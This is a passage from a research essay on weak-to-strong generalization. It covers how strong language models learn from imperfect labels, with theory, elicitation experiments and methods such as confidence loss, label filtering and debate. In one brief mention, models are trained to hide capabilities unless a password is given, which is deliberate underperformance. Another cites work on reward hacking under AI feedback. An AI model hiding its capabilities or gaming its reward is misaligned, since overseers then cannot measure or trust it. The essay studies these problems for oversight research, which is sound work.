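Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10. The student's error is then at most 0.15. The ceiling's error is zero, because the student can represent the truth, so PGR calculated from errors is at least

(0.25 − 0.15) / (0.25 − 0) = 0.40.

When the student trains only a linear layer, the inequality becomes an equality and the student's error is exactly 0.15. The supervisor's error has two parts. The student cannot represent one of them, worth 0.10, and drops it. It can represent the other, worth 0.15, and keeps all of it. **What remains after training is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.**

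Li and Cai show how much this matters when the student cannot represent the truth exactly. They describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the larger component of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent, and 6, worse than the supervisors' own, when it falls inside. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division in linear regression, where the student inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it has learned and only a small fraction of it elsewhere.

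Disagreement with the supervisor is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth better than the supervisor can. A student that answers at random also has a large misfit. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two roles, so that the model with the better representation supervised the one with the worse, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost.

### How far the theorem applies to real fine-tuning

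In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain closely tracked its misfit, but the simple inequality did not hold exactly. On one molecular dataset, the best student's error should have been at most 0.90 but was 1.07. On another, the upper limit was −0.89, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative, and the actual error was 1.39.

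Charikar and colleagues attribute such failures to error terms that the simple theorem leaves out. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

The fine-tuning in the original weak-to-strong experiments is even further from the theorem's assumptions. It adjusts all of a language model's weights, and the functions a network can learn this way do not generally form a convex set. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets in small experiments and found that gain still tracked misfit. However, a large language model may be flexible enough to represent its supervisor exactly. The closest fit then has a misfit of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. In that case, any gain must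 come from stopping training long before it reaches the closest fit.

The original experiments also used classification tasks, with a loss called cross-entropy in place of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to cross-entropy. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another and depends on which set comes first. The extended theorem requires the student's probabilities to come first, whereas standard fine-tuning puts the supervisor's first, so the theorem covers a training method that practitioners do not normally use. It also guarantees lower cross-entropy, which does not always mean higher accuracy.

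I would not, then, use the theorem to predict the PGR of a fine-tuned language model.

 Its value lies in explaining why a student can improve by fitting imperfect labels, and which errors it is likely to keep.

### When neighbouring examples correct a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation for classification. The supervisor can be as crude as a rule that calls a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn this rule perfectly and then make all the same mistakes, but one that represents the meaning of the whole review may do better.

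Suppose the rule labels a negative review positive because it uses "incredible" sarcastically. Many reviews with nearly the same meaning have the correct label. If the student tends to give similar reviews the same answer, it can't easily copy the wrong label without also getting those reviews wrong, which its training penalises.

The theorem needs enough connections between correctly and wrongly labelled examples. Lang and colleagues measure these connections with a number c. Roughly, any sufficiently large group containing a fraction p of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than c × p of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, the theorem implies

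student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c),

where α is the supervisor's error rate. Suppose α is 0.20, the student disagrees with 15% of the weak labels and c is 0.8. The student's error is then at most 0.15 − 0.04, or 0.11, which is well below the supervisor's.

Lang and colleagues tested the rule on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's representation of each review. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The estimated c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected the rule's errors where the theory predicted it would.

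This result comes from one dataset with a very simple supervisor, and the estimates of c depend on paraphrases that language models wrote. Still, the same student corrected one group of errors and kept the other, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

### Smaller gains from similar models

A student has little chance of correcting mistakes that it was already inclined to make. To look for this effect, Goel and colleagues measured how similar each supervisor's predictions were to its student's before weak-to-strong training. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions, so the measure subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by chance.

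Goel and colleagues found that the more similar students were to their supervisors, the less they gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, because the correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore accounts for a modest share of the remaining variation, about 12%. The researchers caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

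Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. This trend is worrying if similarity does reduce the gain. However, they compared models of roughly equal ability, whereas weak-to-strong pairs are unequal by design, so their errors need not converge in the same way.

### What better training could remove

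The errors that students learn late are the ones better training can most clearly remove. Using clean labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of these errors. A practical method would have to find when to stop, or slow the learning of errors, without clean labels. This seems possible, since the confidence loss considerably reduced overfitting on the language tasks.

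Random errors are less of a problem. Ordinary training already averages them out, and more labels help.

Systematic errors that the student learns along with the task are harder to prevent. If training stopped earlier, the student would also learn less of the task, and more labels from the same supervisor would repeat the same errors. A better method has to use information that favors correct answers over the supervisor's errors, either from the student's own pretraining or from signs that particular labels are unreliable.

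Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used the second kind of information. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers were most consistent. They fine-tuned the much larger Llama 3 70B on these. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PGR rose from 7% with all the labels to 99% with only the labels they kept.

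Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. The published figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the change in PGR makes the improvement look larger than it is. Even so, the supervisor's answers contained enough information to identify many of the harmful labels.

Filtering out questions that the supervisor answers inconsistently tends to remove the harder ones, because a supervisor is most consistent on easy questions. On a harder set of problems, stricter filtering reduced the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and beyond a certain point the student got worse. Filtering for consistency also can't catch a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. If the student's pretraining doesn't favour the right answer either, a better training procedure can't correct the mistake without better information.

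## What the student already knew before training

If weak labels only elicit knowledge, as Burns and colleagues argue, recovery should depend on whether the student learned the relevant concept in pretraining and whether that concept is salient. A concept is salient if a simple method can readily find it in the student's internal representations.

Salience is still loosely defined, and Burns and colleagues list finding a good definition as an open question. In practice, researchers measure related things, such as how well a short prompt brings out the knowledge, or how well a simple classifier performs using only the model's internal activations. These measures can give different results.

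Elicitation does not explain everything, since the students that Goel and colleagues trained also seem to have learned something new from their supervisors. On questions that the clean-label model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the students were 71.9% accurate. The researchers attribute this to elicitation, because the supervisor had no correct answer to pass on. Guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the figure somewhat overstates the effect of elicitation.

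### Prompts and probes

Burns and colleagues tested how much of their models' knowledge they could bring out with almost no training. On seven representative language tasks, they prompted the models with no examples and with five correctly labelled examples, then compared the results with fine-tuning on correct labels. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved drastically at the largest. For the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

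Five yes-or-no labels contain at most five bits of information. The example questions also show the model what the task looks like, but five labelled examples could not teach it commonsense reasoning. The largest models must already have had most of the necessary knowledge, perhaps because their pretraining text contained similar questions with human answers.

Accuracy was lower when the five labels came from a weak supervisor than when they were correct, so wrong labels reduce accuracy even where the student's knowledge is easy to elicit. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels still matched or beat naive fine-tuning on them, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting.

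The other test used linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations and leave the model unchanged. If a probe does well, the concept is present in an accessible form. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on clean labels were 72% accurate, and models fully fine-tuned on clean labels were 82% accurate. So the final layer of the pretrained model did not represent most of these tasks in a completely linear way.

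Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a probe on clean labels afterwards. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the distance between 72% and 82%, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to find. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naively fine-tuned students' own answers, which means the students' representations separated right from wrong better than their outputs did.

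Part of the shortfall on these tasks therefore arises in the last step, where the model turns its representation into an answer. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the students knew 78% of the answers and failed to give them, because the probe learned from clean labels and could have used them to learn a rule that the model never applied.

### Training on the text without the preferences

Burns and colleagues tried to raise salience directly on reward modelling, where their results were weakest. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on unlabelled online reviews learns to represent sentiment clearly, so they gave students extra training on the text of the conversations and responses, without the human preferences. They called this generative fine-tuning. The text included the responses that people had ranked worst, so it should not have revealed which ones they preferred.

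PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model with the same extra training, a large improvement on the 10% or so from naive fine-tuning. When the researchers also used clean labels to stop training at the best point, PGR reached roughly 30 to 40%, which is competitive with the results on language tasks and chess.

The supervisor had not changed, so a lack of information in its labels cannot explain why those 10 to 20 points were missing. This is good evidence for the method explanation but weaker evidence about salience, since the experiment measured PGR and not how clearly the students represented human preferences before and after. The students may also have gained new knowledge about what a good response looks like, because some of the responses they learned to produce came from people or from stronger models.

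### When students begin to overtake their supervisors

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with too little pretraining should fail. Yao and colleagues tested this with Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and models of about one billion parameters as supervisors.

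Both tasks were reward modelling, based on judgments of which response is more helpful (the HH-RLHF dataset) or more harmless (CAI-Harmless). For each dataset, Yao and colleagues set aside 4,000 examples with clean labels, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. They trained each student for one pass over the weakly labelled examples and averaged the results over five random seeds.

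Students from early checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. At later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's and eventually levelled off, though it fluctuated a good deal from one checkpoint to the next. The pattern was similar for both model families and both datasets, and Yao and colleagues call it a phase transition.

It is less clear that the transition has much to do with weak labels. A larger model pretrained on very little text may do worse than its supervisor whatever labels it learns from. In that case there is no performance gap to recover, and the transition only marks the point where the larger model starts to outperform its supervisor.

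Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each checkpoint with correct labels, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the weak-to-strong students over the first 50 checkpoints. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy explained by a straight-line relationship with probe accuracy. The last column gives the same figure for evaluation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

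| Student and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three cases and no better in the fourth. This fits the idea that students do well when the concept is easy to read off from the model's representations, but some of the correlation may result from the experimental setup. Yao and colleagues describe measuring the students' accuracy with a linear layer on top of a frozen model. Such a student is itself a linear probe, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones, so the two accuracies would tend to rise together. Students that update all their weights would give a fairer test.

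### A plateau set by the supervisor's bias

Yao and colleagues derive an early gain and a later plateau from a mathematical model in which the correct label depends on how far an input lies along one direction in d-dimensional space. The student is also a direction in this space, and training rotates it. Pretraining sets its starting direction to the one along which the unlabelled data vary most.

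A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth when d is large. With a number of examples proportional to d, it stays there, even if every label is correct. A student that starts close enough to the truth behaves differently. After T training steps, its expected squared distance from the truth is at most

w × D₀ + (1 − w) × D∞,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks with every step, so the limit slides from D₀ towards D∞. D₀ is 2 − 2τ, where τ is the lowest correlation with the truth at which the theorem applies. The other end of the slide is

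D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

The first term comes from the randomness of individual training examples, and it shrinks with a smaller step size δ. G measures the size of that randomness. The second term depends only on the supervisor's bias φ and on μ, the strength of the pull that correct labels would exert. If τ is 0.7 and φ/μ is 0.2, the limit starts at 0.6 and can fall to a minimum of about 0.08 with very small steps. Halving the supervisor's bias would lower that minimum to 0.02.

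This is an upper limit on the student's error, so it does not prove that a student must get stuck at the floor. In the simulations, students that started with a correlation of 0.7 or 0.9 with the truth improved quickly, levelled off and later drifted slowly back towards the supervisor. But those students were already closer to the truth before training began than their supervisor, whose correlation was only 0.5.

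Yao and colleagues interpret the plateau in their language-model results as the same floor, I think prematurely. The theorem describes what happens during fine-tuning, but the plateau appears over the course of pretraining, with the amount of fine-tuning held fixed. The probes, which learned from correct labels, also levelled off, so the later checkpoints may have stopped getting better at representing these tasks. Repeating the experiment with a more accurate supervisor would help show which limit the students had reached.

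### Knowing roughly where to look

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student with partial knowledge of a concept. It models the reward for a response as a sum of contributions from several tasks, each depending on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining gives the student a smaller subspace of s dimensions that contains the right direction for each task, but it does not give the student the directions themselves.

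The supervisor is a small network that has approximately learned the direction for one task. It scores inputs that the student generates, nearly all of which lie inside the relevant subspace. Awano and Suzuki prove that after roughly s^1.5 examples, a fixed share of the student's neurons for that task align with the right direction. The number of examples does not depend on d, apart from logarithmic factors, because pretraining has already narrowed the search. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, many of these neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

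This blurs the line between eliciting and teaching. The student learns from the weak labels which direction matters, but it would need far more labels if it had to search the whole space.

The theory explains less about PGR than its title suggests. The guarantee on the student's alignment can be no tighter than the supervisor's own error, or than the share of inputs outside the right subspace. PGR compares accuracy on the supervisor's task, and the proof does not show that the student beats the supervisor at that task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the task and also keeps features the supervisor never had, which are useful for other tasks.

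Awano and Suzuki's work suggests a reason why generative fine-tuning helps with reward modelling. Training on task text may concentrate the student's inputs in the right subspace and so improve the alignment it can reach. It might also pull features for other tasks into that subspace, making the student more likely to lose them. This is an interpretation of the original result, since their own experiments used two-layer networks and artificial data.

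### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

On a zero-shot test, in which a model answers without any examples, a student that lacks a concept can give the same wrong answers as one that has the concept but does not show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked pretrained Llama 3 models to judge whether answers were true, whether mathematical solutions were correct and which of two chatbot responses was better. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, the models often did no better than chance. The researchers then had each model search for a set of labels that it could predict from one another and that obeyed simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. This method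 used no outside labels but matched training on correct labels for truthfulness and mathematics, so the models must already have had those concepts.

Wen and colleagues designed a task to defeat the method. They told a 70-billion-parameter model to pick the better of two poems, and secretly counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. The model scored at chance. It surely had the concept of the sun and could presumably have found the word in a poem, but it had no information that the researchers were judging poems this way. A few labels, even imperfect ones, would have helped, so a student can have every concept it needs and still depend on its supervisor to indicate which one to use.

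Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge requires some training. The test is how much a model has to absorb before it performs well. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length (EDL). They record the model's loss on each training label just before the model trains on it, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label given the model's prediction. From the total, they subtract what the same number of labels would cost under the finished model:

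EDL = sum of losses before each update − n × final test loss.

Suppose two students train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.3 bits. One guesses for 10 examples and then drops straight to 0.3 bits, so its EDL is 10 × 0.7, or 7 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its excess loss averages 0.35 bits per label and its EDL is about 350 bits. The first student very likely had the knowledge already, and the second was probably learning it.

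*Bits That Count* (2026) finds that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is often enough to unlock much of a model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, too few to store much new knowledge, recovered up to half of the performance gap. However, Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format of an answer also produces a quick early gain, so researchers need to rule that out before treating such a gain as evidence that the model already had the capability.

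Failed prompts are poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless the user supplied a password, then tried to recover those capabilities without it. They report that fine-tuning worked best, prompting with a few examples worked acceptably, and directly adjusting the models' activations was ineffective.

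The ceiling model used to calculate PGR trains on a large set of clean labels, some of which may teach it new things. If they do, the shortfall includes knowledge that the student never had and that weak labels could not have elicited.

Researchers could test how much the student already knew by training separate copies of it on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clean labels. If a few dozen labels bring accuracy close to that of a student trained on the full clean set, the student already had the concept and the weak labels failed to bring it out. If accuracy keeps rising with thousands of labels, much of the gap exists because clean labels teach the student things that weak labels don't.

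### Why reward modelling does worse than the language tasks

According to the salience account, the tasks differ because pretraining text covers some concepts more than others. People often discuss in that text whether a review is favourable or a scientific claim is true, so large models represent these concepts clearly. Text about which of two chatbot responses a paid labeller would choose is much rarer. Students would therefore need only a hint from the supervisor on the language tasks, but on reward modelling they would have to rely on its labels, including the wrong ones.

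Several measurements are consistent with this account. The largest models could already do many of the language tasks when prompted, and generative fine-tuning improved reward modelling without better labels. Yao and colleagues found that students' performance on preference tasks rose with that of linear probes. None of these experiments compares salience across the two kinds of task, so the account remains a conjecture.

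Two results also fit this account poorly. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Salience alone predicts the opposite, because larger models should represent chess at least as clearly as smaller ones. Wen and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model judged chatbot responses better after training on its own labels than after training on labels from individual people, so it clearly had a usable concept of a helpful and harmless response. Their models and data differed from those of the original experiment, so the comparison is loose, but the result counts against the simplest version of the account, in which language models lack the concept that reward modelling requires.

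A better explanation may be that the student already has the concept, but also has too many others that it could use instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels for the task at hand, or only labels for an easier one. In one dataset, each public statement was either true or false and also leaned left or right politically. Even when the prompt specified truth, most methods sorted the statements by politics because that feature was more salient to the model. On mathematics problems, performance also fell when the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

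Salience is therefore relative, so a student may represent the right concept well and still learn to predict another that it represents better. A small supervisor's labels for chatbot responses may correlate with length, tone, confidence and formatting about as strongly as with quality. This would explain why reward modelling works poorly even in models that represent helpfulness well, but nobody has shown that this happened in the ChatGPT data.

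Goel and colleagues offer a different partial answer, which is that students gain more on tasks where their errors differ from the supervisor's. They studied only language tasks, so their result helps explain why weak-to-strong training works better on some language tasks than others, but it doesn't address reward modelling. Yao and colleagues tested only reward modelling. A direct test would use the same students for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, measure how few clean labels each student needs on each, and check whether that number predicts PGR.

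## Training methods that recover more of the gap

If students know more than naive fine-tuning brings out, a better training procedure should recover more of the performance gap. Several procedures do. Any gain from a procedure that uses only the weak labels, the unlabelled questions and the student itself supports the view that current methods are immature. But some procedures also use clean labels from another dataset, or change the weak labels by helping the supervisor, and their gains may come from these additions.

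### Training on the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks with an auxiliary confidence loss, which adds a second term to the standard loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from a target. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is equivalent to training the student on one blended label:

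target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.8. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement.

Burns and colleagues start α at zero and raise it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once α reaches 0.5, the blended target falls on the same side as the student's own answer whatever the weak label is. The largest students reach this point about 13% of the way through training. After that, no weak label can directly reverse the student's answer to the same question, though training on other questions may still change it. Most of the supervisor's influence therefore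 comes early, which fits the idea that weak labels mainly show the student which task to do.

The median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. It copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using clean labels to decide when to stop training added only about 5 percentage points to PGR, compared with 15 under naive fine-tuning.

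The method did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning with smaller students. It also helped little, or made results worse, on datasets where larger models were less accurate even with clean labels.

The confidence loss needs very little extra information. Its rounding cutoff adjusts so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which builds in the knowledge that half of the answers are correct. This balancing made little difference on most datasets but helped significantly on a few. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion from the weak labels when the classes are unbalanced, though related confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced data. They also tuned their settings on eight of the datasets, using smaller models. None of this seems enough to explain the 55-point rise, so the result is strong evidence that naive fine-tuning was wasting information on these tasks.

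It is less clear how well the result holds for other models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the confidence loss with Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors. The loss raised PGR in four of six cases, made almost no difference in one and left the student worse than its supervisor in the other.

Their own method uses the student's answers more sparingly. They have the student answer questions from a separate dataset with clean labels, then train a classifier to predict from a question whether the student will answer it correctly. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when the predicted probability that it is correct is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives PGR for each method.

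| Supervisor and dataset | Naive fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method did best every time, but sometimes by a small margin. On SciQ with the Qwen supervisor, the difference between 0.59 and 0.71 comes from 1.1 points of accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the student with the GPT-2 supervisor recovered only 15% of the gap.

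The confidence loss may help little on datasets like BoolQ, where GPT-2's labels were only 65% accurate and naive fine-tuning barely improved on them. A student that has not learned the task from its weak labels has little to gain from becoming more confident in its own answers. The selective method partly avoids this problem, but it needs clean labels from another dataset, so its gains are weaker evidence that the weak labels were sufficient.

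### Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size

Bootstrapping replaces one large step between supervisor and student with several small ones. The weak supervisor labels data for a somewhat larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. Alignment researchers had long proposed a similar process for superhuman AI, in which people align a slightly superhuman system and then use it to help align a more capable one.

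Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping with two intermediate models. On chess puzzles, accuracy levelled off as the student grew under naive fine-tuning, but kept rising with bootstrapping. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Their explanation is that chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so only chess had much to gain from smaller steps. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the ceilings for three successively larger models are 30%, 40% and 50%, and every step recovers 40% of its gap. One large step takes the largest model to 32%. Three smaller steps produce students that score 24%, 30.4% and 38.2%, so bootstrapping should help even if PGR does not depend on the size of the gap. When it doesn't help, the later steps probably recover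 a smaller share of their gaps than the early ones, perhaps because each student copies the systematic errors of the one before.

Bootstrapping needs intermediate models and more unlabelled data, but no extra clean labels. The improvement therefore supports the immature-methods explanation for chess. However, Burns and colleagues used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step, so the whole chain used three times as many weakly labelled puzzles as naive fine-tuning did.

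*Trust Functions* tests a longer chain on chess, from Qwen3-0.6B up to Qwen3-14B. Plain bootstrapping raised the largest student's accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%. When the researchers also removed unreliable labels at each step, the largest student reached 48.2%. With the same filter, it scored 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. A student trained on the same number of clean labels scored about 40%.

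### Filtering the weak labels

The simplest filter keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% in each class. This helped when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

*Trust Functions* uses the supervisor's internal state, instead of its stated confidence, to choose which of its answers to train the student on. The researchers record the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer. They train a small neural network on a dataset with clean labels to predict from these activations whether the answer is right. They then use the network to score the supervisor's answers to the unlabelled target questions, and fine-tune the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

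For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the network was trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, without any labels from the benchmarks themselves. With Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, about 98% of the labels the network kept were correct. The most striking improvement was for OLMo2-13B, which naive fine-tuning had barely helped. Training on filtered labels raised its accuracy to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% with clean labels.

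Filtered labels did not differ significantly from clean ones in five of eight supervisor-student pairings, did better in one and did worse in two. In mathematics, training on filtered labels recovered 89% to 92% of the gap, measured from the untrained student rather than the supervisor. But naive fine-tuning recovered 72% to 85% in the same pairings, so filtering added 6 to 20 percentage points.

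The mathematics results do not depend entirely on Qwen students. The Llama model that got worse with naive fine-tuning reached 51.1% with filtered labels, close to the 51.7% it reached with clean ones.

Chess results depended heavily on the model family. Filtered labels matched or beat clean ones for most Qwen students, but raised PGR only from 0.35 to 0.52 for OLMo2-7B.

Being level with clean labels also means being level with the same number of them. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers counted how many questions the supervisor had answered correctly and gave every method that many examples, up to 2,000. This is a fair way to compare filters, but a student trained on every available clean label might have scored higher. Counting the correct answers required clean labels for the target questions, though the researchers used them only to set the amount of data. For practical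 use, they suggest choosing a cutoff with a small labelled sample from the target task. In their example, a cutoff chosen this way kept 16% of the weak labels, and fewer than one in ten of those were wrong.

#### Clean labels behind the filter

The network needs many clean labels from a closely related task. On chess, its AUC was 0.76 after training on 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. A network trained on MMLU had an AUC of 0.92 on the other multiple-choice benchmarks, while one trained on chess scored only 0.56 on the same benchmarks, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

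Anyone with that many related clean labels could also train the student on them. For chess, the labelled puzzles came from the same collection as the unlabelled ones. *Trust Functions* does not compare its results with a student trained directly on the labelled source data, so it cannot show whether the weak labels added any benefit beyond that data. That comparison matters because correct labels on easy questions can teach a model much of what it needs to answer harder ones.

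Far fewer clean labels might be enough. One of the simpler filters put five worked examples in front of each question before measuring the supervisor's confidence in its answer. For OLMo2-7B, this raised accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0%, about 60% of the improvement from the trust function, which reached 73.7%. For OLMo2-13B, it produced about half of the improvement.

Filtering also changes which questions the student sees. The chess filter favoured easier puzzles, so the researchers trained other students on randomly chosen puzzles with the usual labels and the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set.

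These puzzles kept their ordinary weak labels, including the errors. The change raised one of the two smaller students from 22.1% to 24.8% and the other from 27.0% to 29.7%, but it did not help the two larger ones. Easier questions therefore explain only part of the gain.

Training on easy questions can leave a model weak on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with clean labels, the models did well on the test set overall but no better than untrained models on the hardest puzzles. Shi and colleagues found a similar weakness in filtered mathematics questions. They added a second stage to improve the questions as well as the labels, and PGR reached 100% for some models.

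The success of trust functions only partly supports the explanation that current methods are immature. It shows that the supervisor's activations contain information about its mistakes that its labels don't. But extracting that information requires clean labels, and nobody can record a human supervisor's activations in this way.

### Debate and ensembles

A weak supervisor can also produce better labels if the strong model helps it. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had a strong model argue for opposing answers to each question. They then trained the weak supervisor on the questions and arguments together, using clean labels. The supervisor labelled new questions with the help of similar arguments, and the strong student trained on those labels.

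The strong model argues for wrong answers as well as right ones, so its arguments are not trustworthy. The researchers hoped that a weak model could tell which of two arguments is better even when it couldn't have found the answer itself. Because the arguments are long and a single weak model may misread them, they combined the judgments of several in an ensemble. They report that debate and the ensemble together improved results on the language tasks from the original study.

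*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a similar procedure for SciQ. One auxiliary model argues for a proposed answer and another argues against it. After several rounds, the weak supervisor reads their final explanations and decides whether the answer is correct.

Debate may need a supervisor of at least moderate ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it beat their baselines only when the judge's capability was above a threshold. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, extra turns of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this weakened judge, three turns worked better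 than two, and two better than one. Preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge found no advantage for a third turn. The two findings are compatible if a judge has to be good enough to follow the arguments but gains little from them once it can solve the problem alone.

Ensembles that don't use debate have a mixed record. *Trust Functions* includes a filter that keeps only the labels on which two weak supervisors agree. With this filter, recovery rose from 12% to 39% for OLMo2-13B but fell from 87% to 75% for Qwen3-14B. Agreement is useful evidence that a label is correct only if the supervisors make different mistakes, and two small models may well make the same ones.

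Debate gives the supervisor the strong model's arguments as extra information. This requires nothing from outside the original experiment, which already included the strong model and the clean labels that train the supervisor. But debate changes the weak labels, so a gain from it shows that the two models together could have produced better supervision. It doesn't show whether a better training method could have recovered as much from the original labels.

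### Training without a supervisor's labels

Wen and colleagues went furthest in relying on the student. Their search for labels that a model can predict from one another, called internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores a complete set of labels as

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

The researchers measure mutual predictability by adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to each label when shown all the other labelled examples. The total is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. Contradictions are violations of the logical rules that the labels must obey. The rules matter because labelling every example "true" would also make the labels highly predictable.

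Checking every possible set of labels is infeasible, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. It repairs any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that improves the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. This helps it escape from a bad start.

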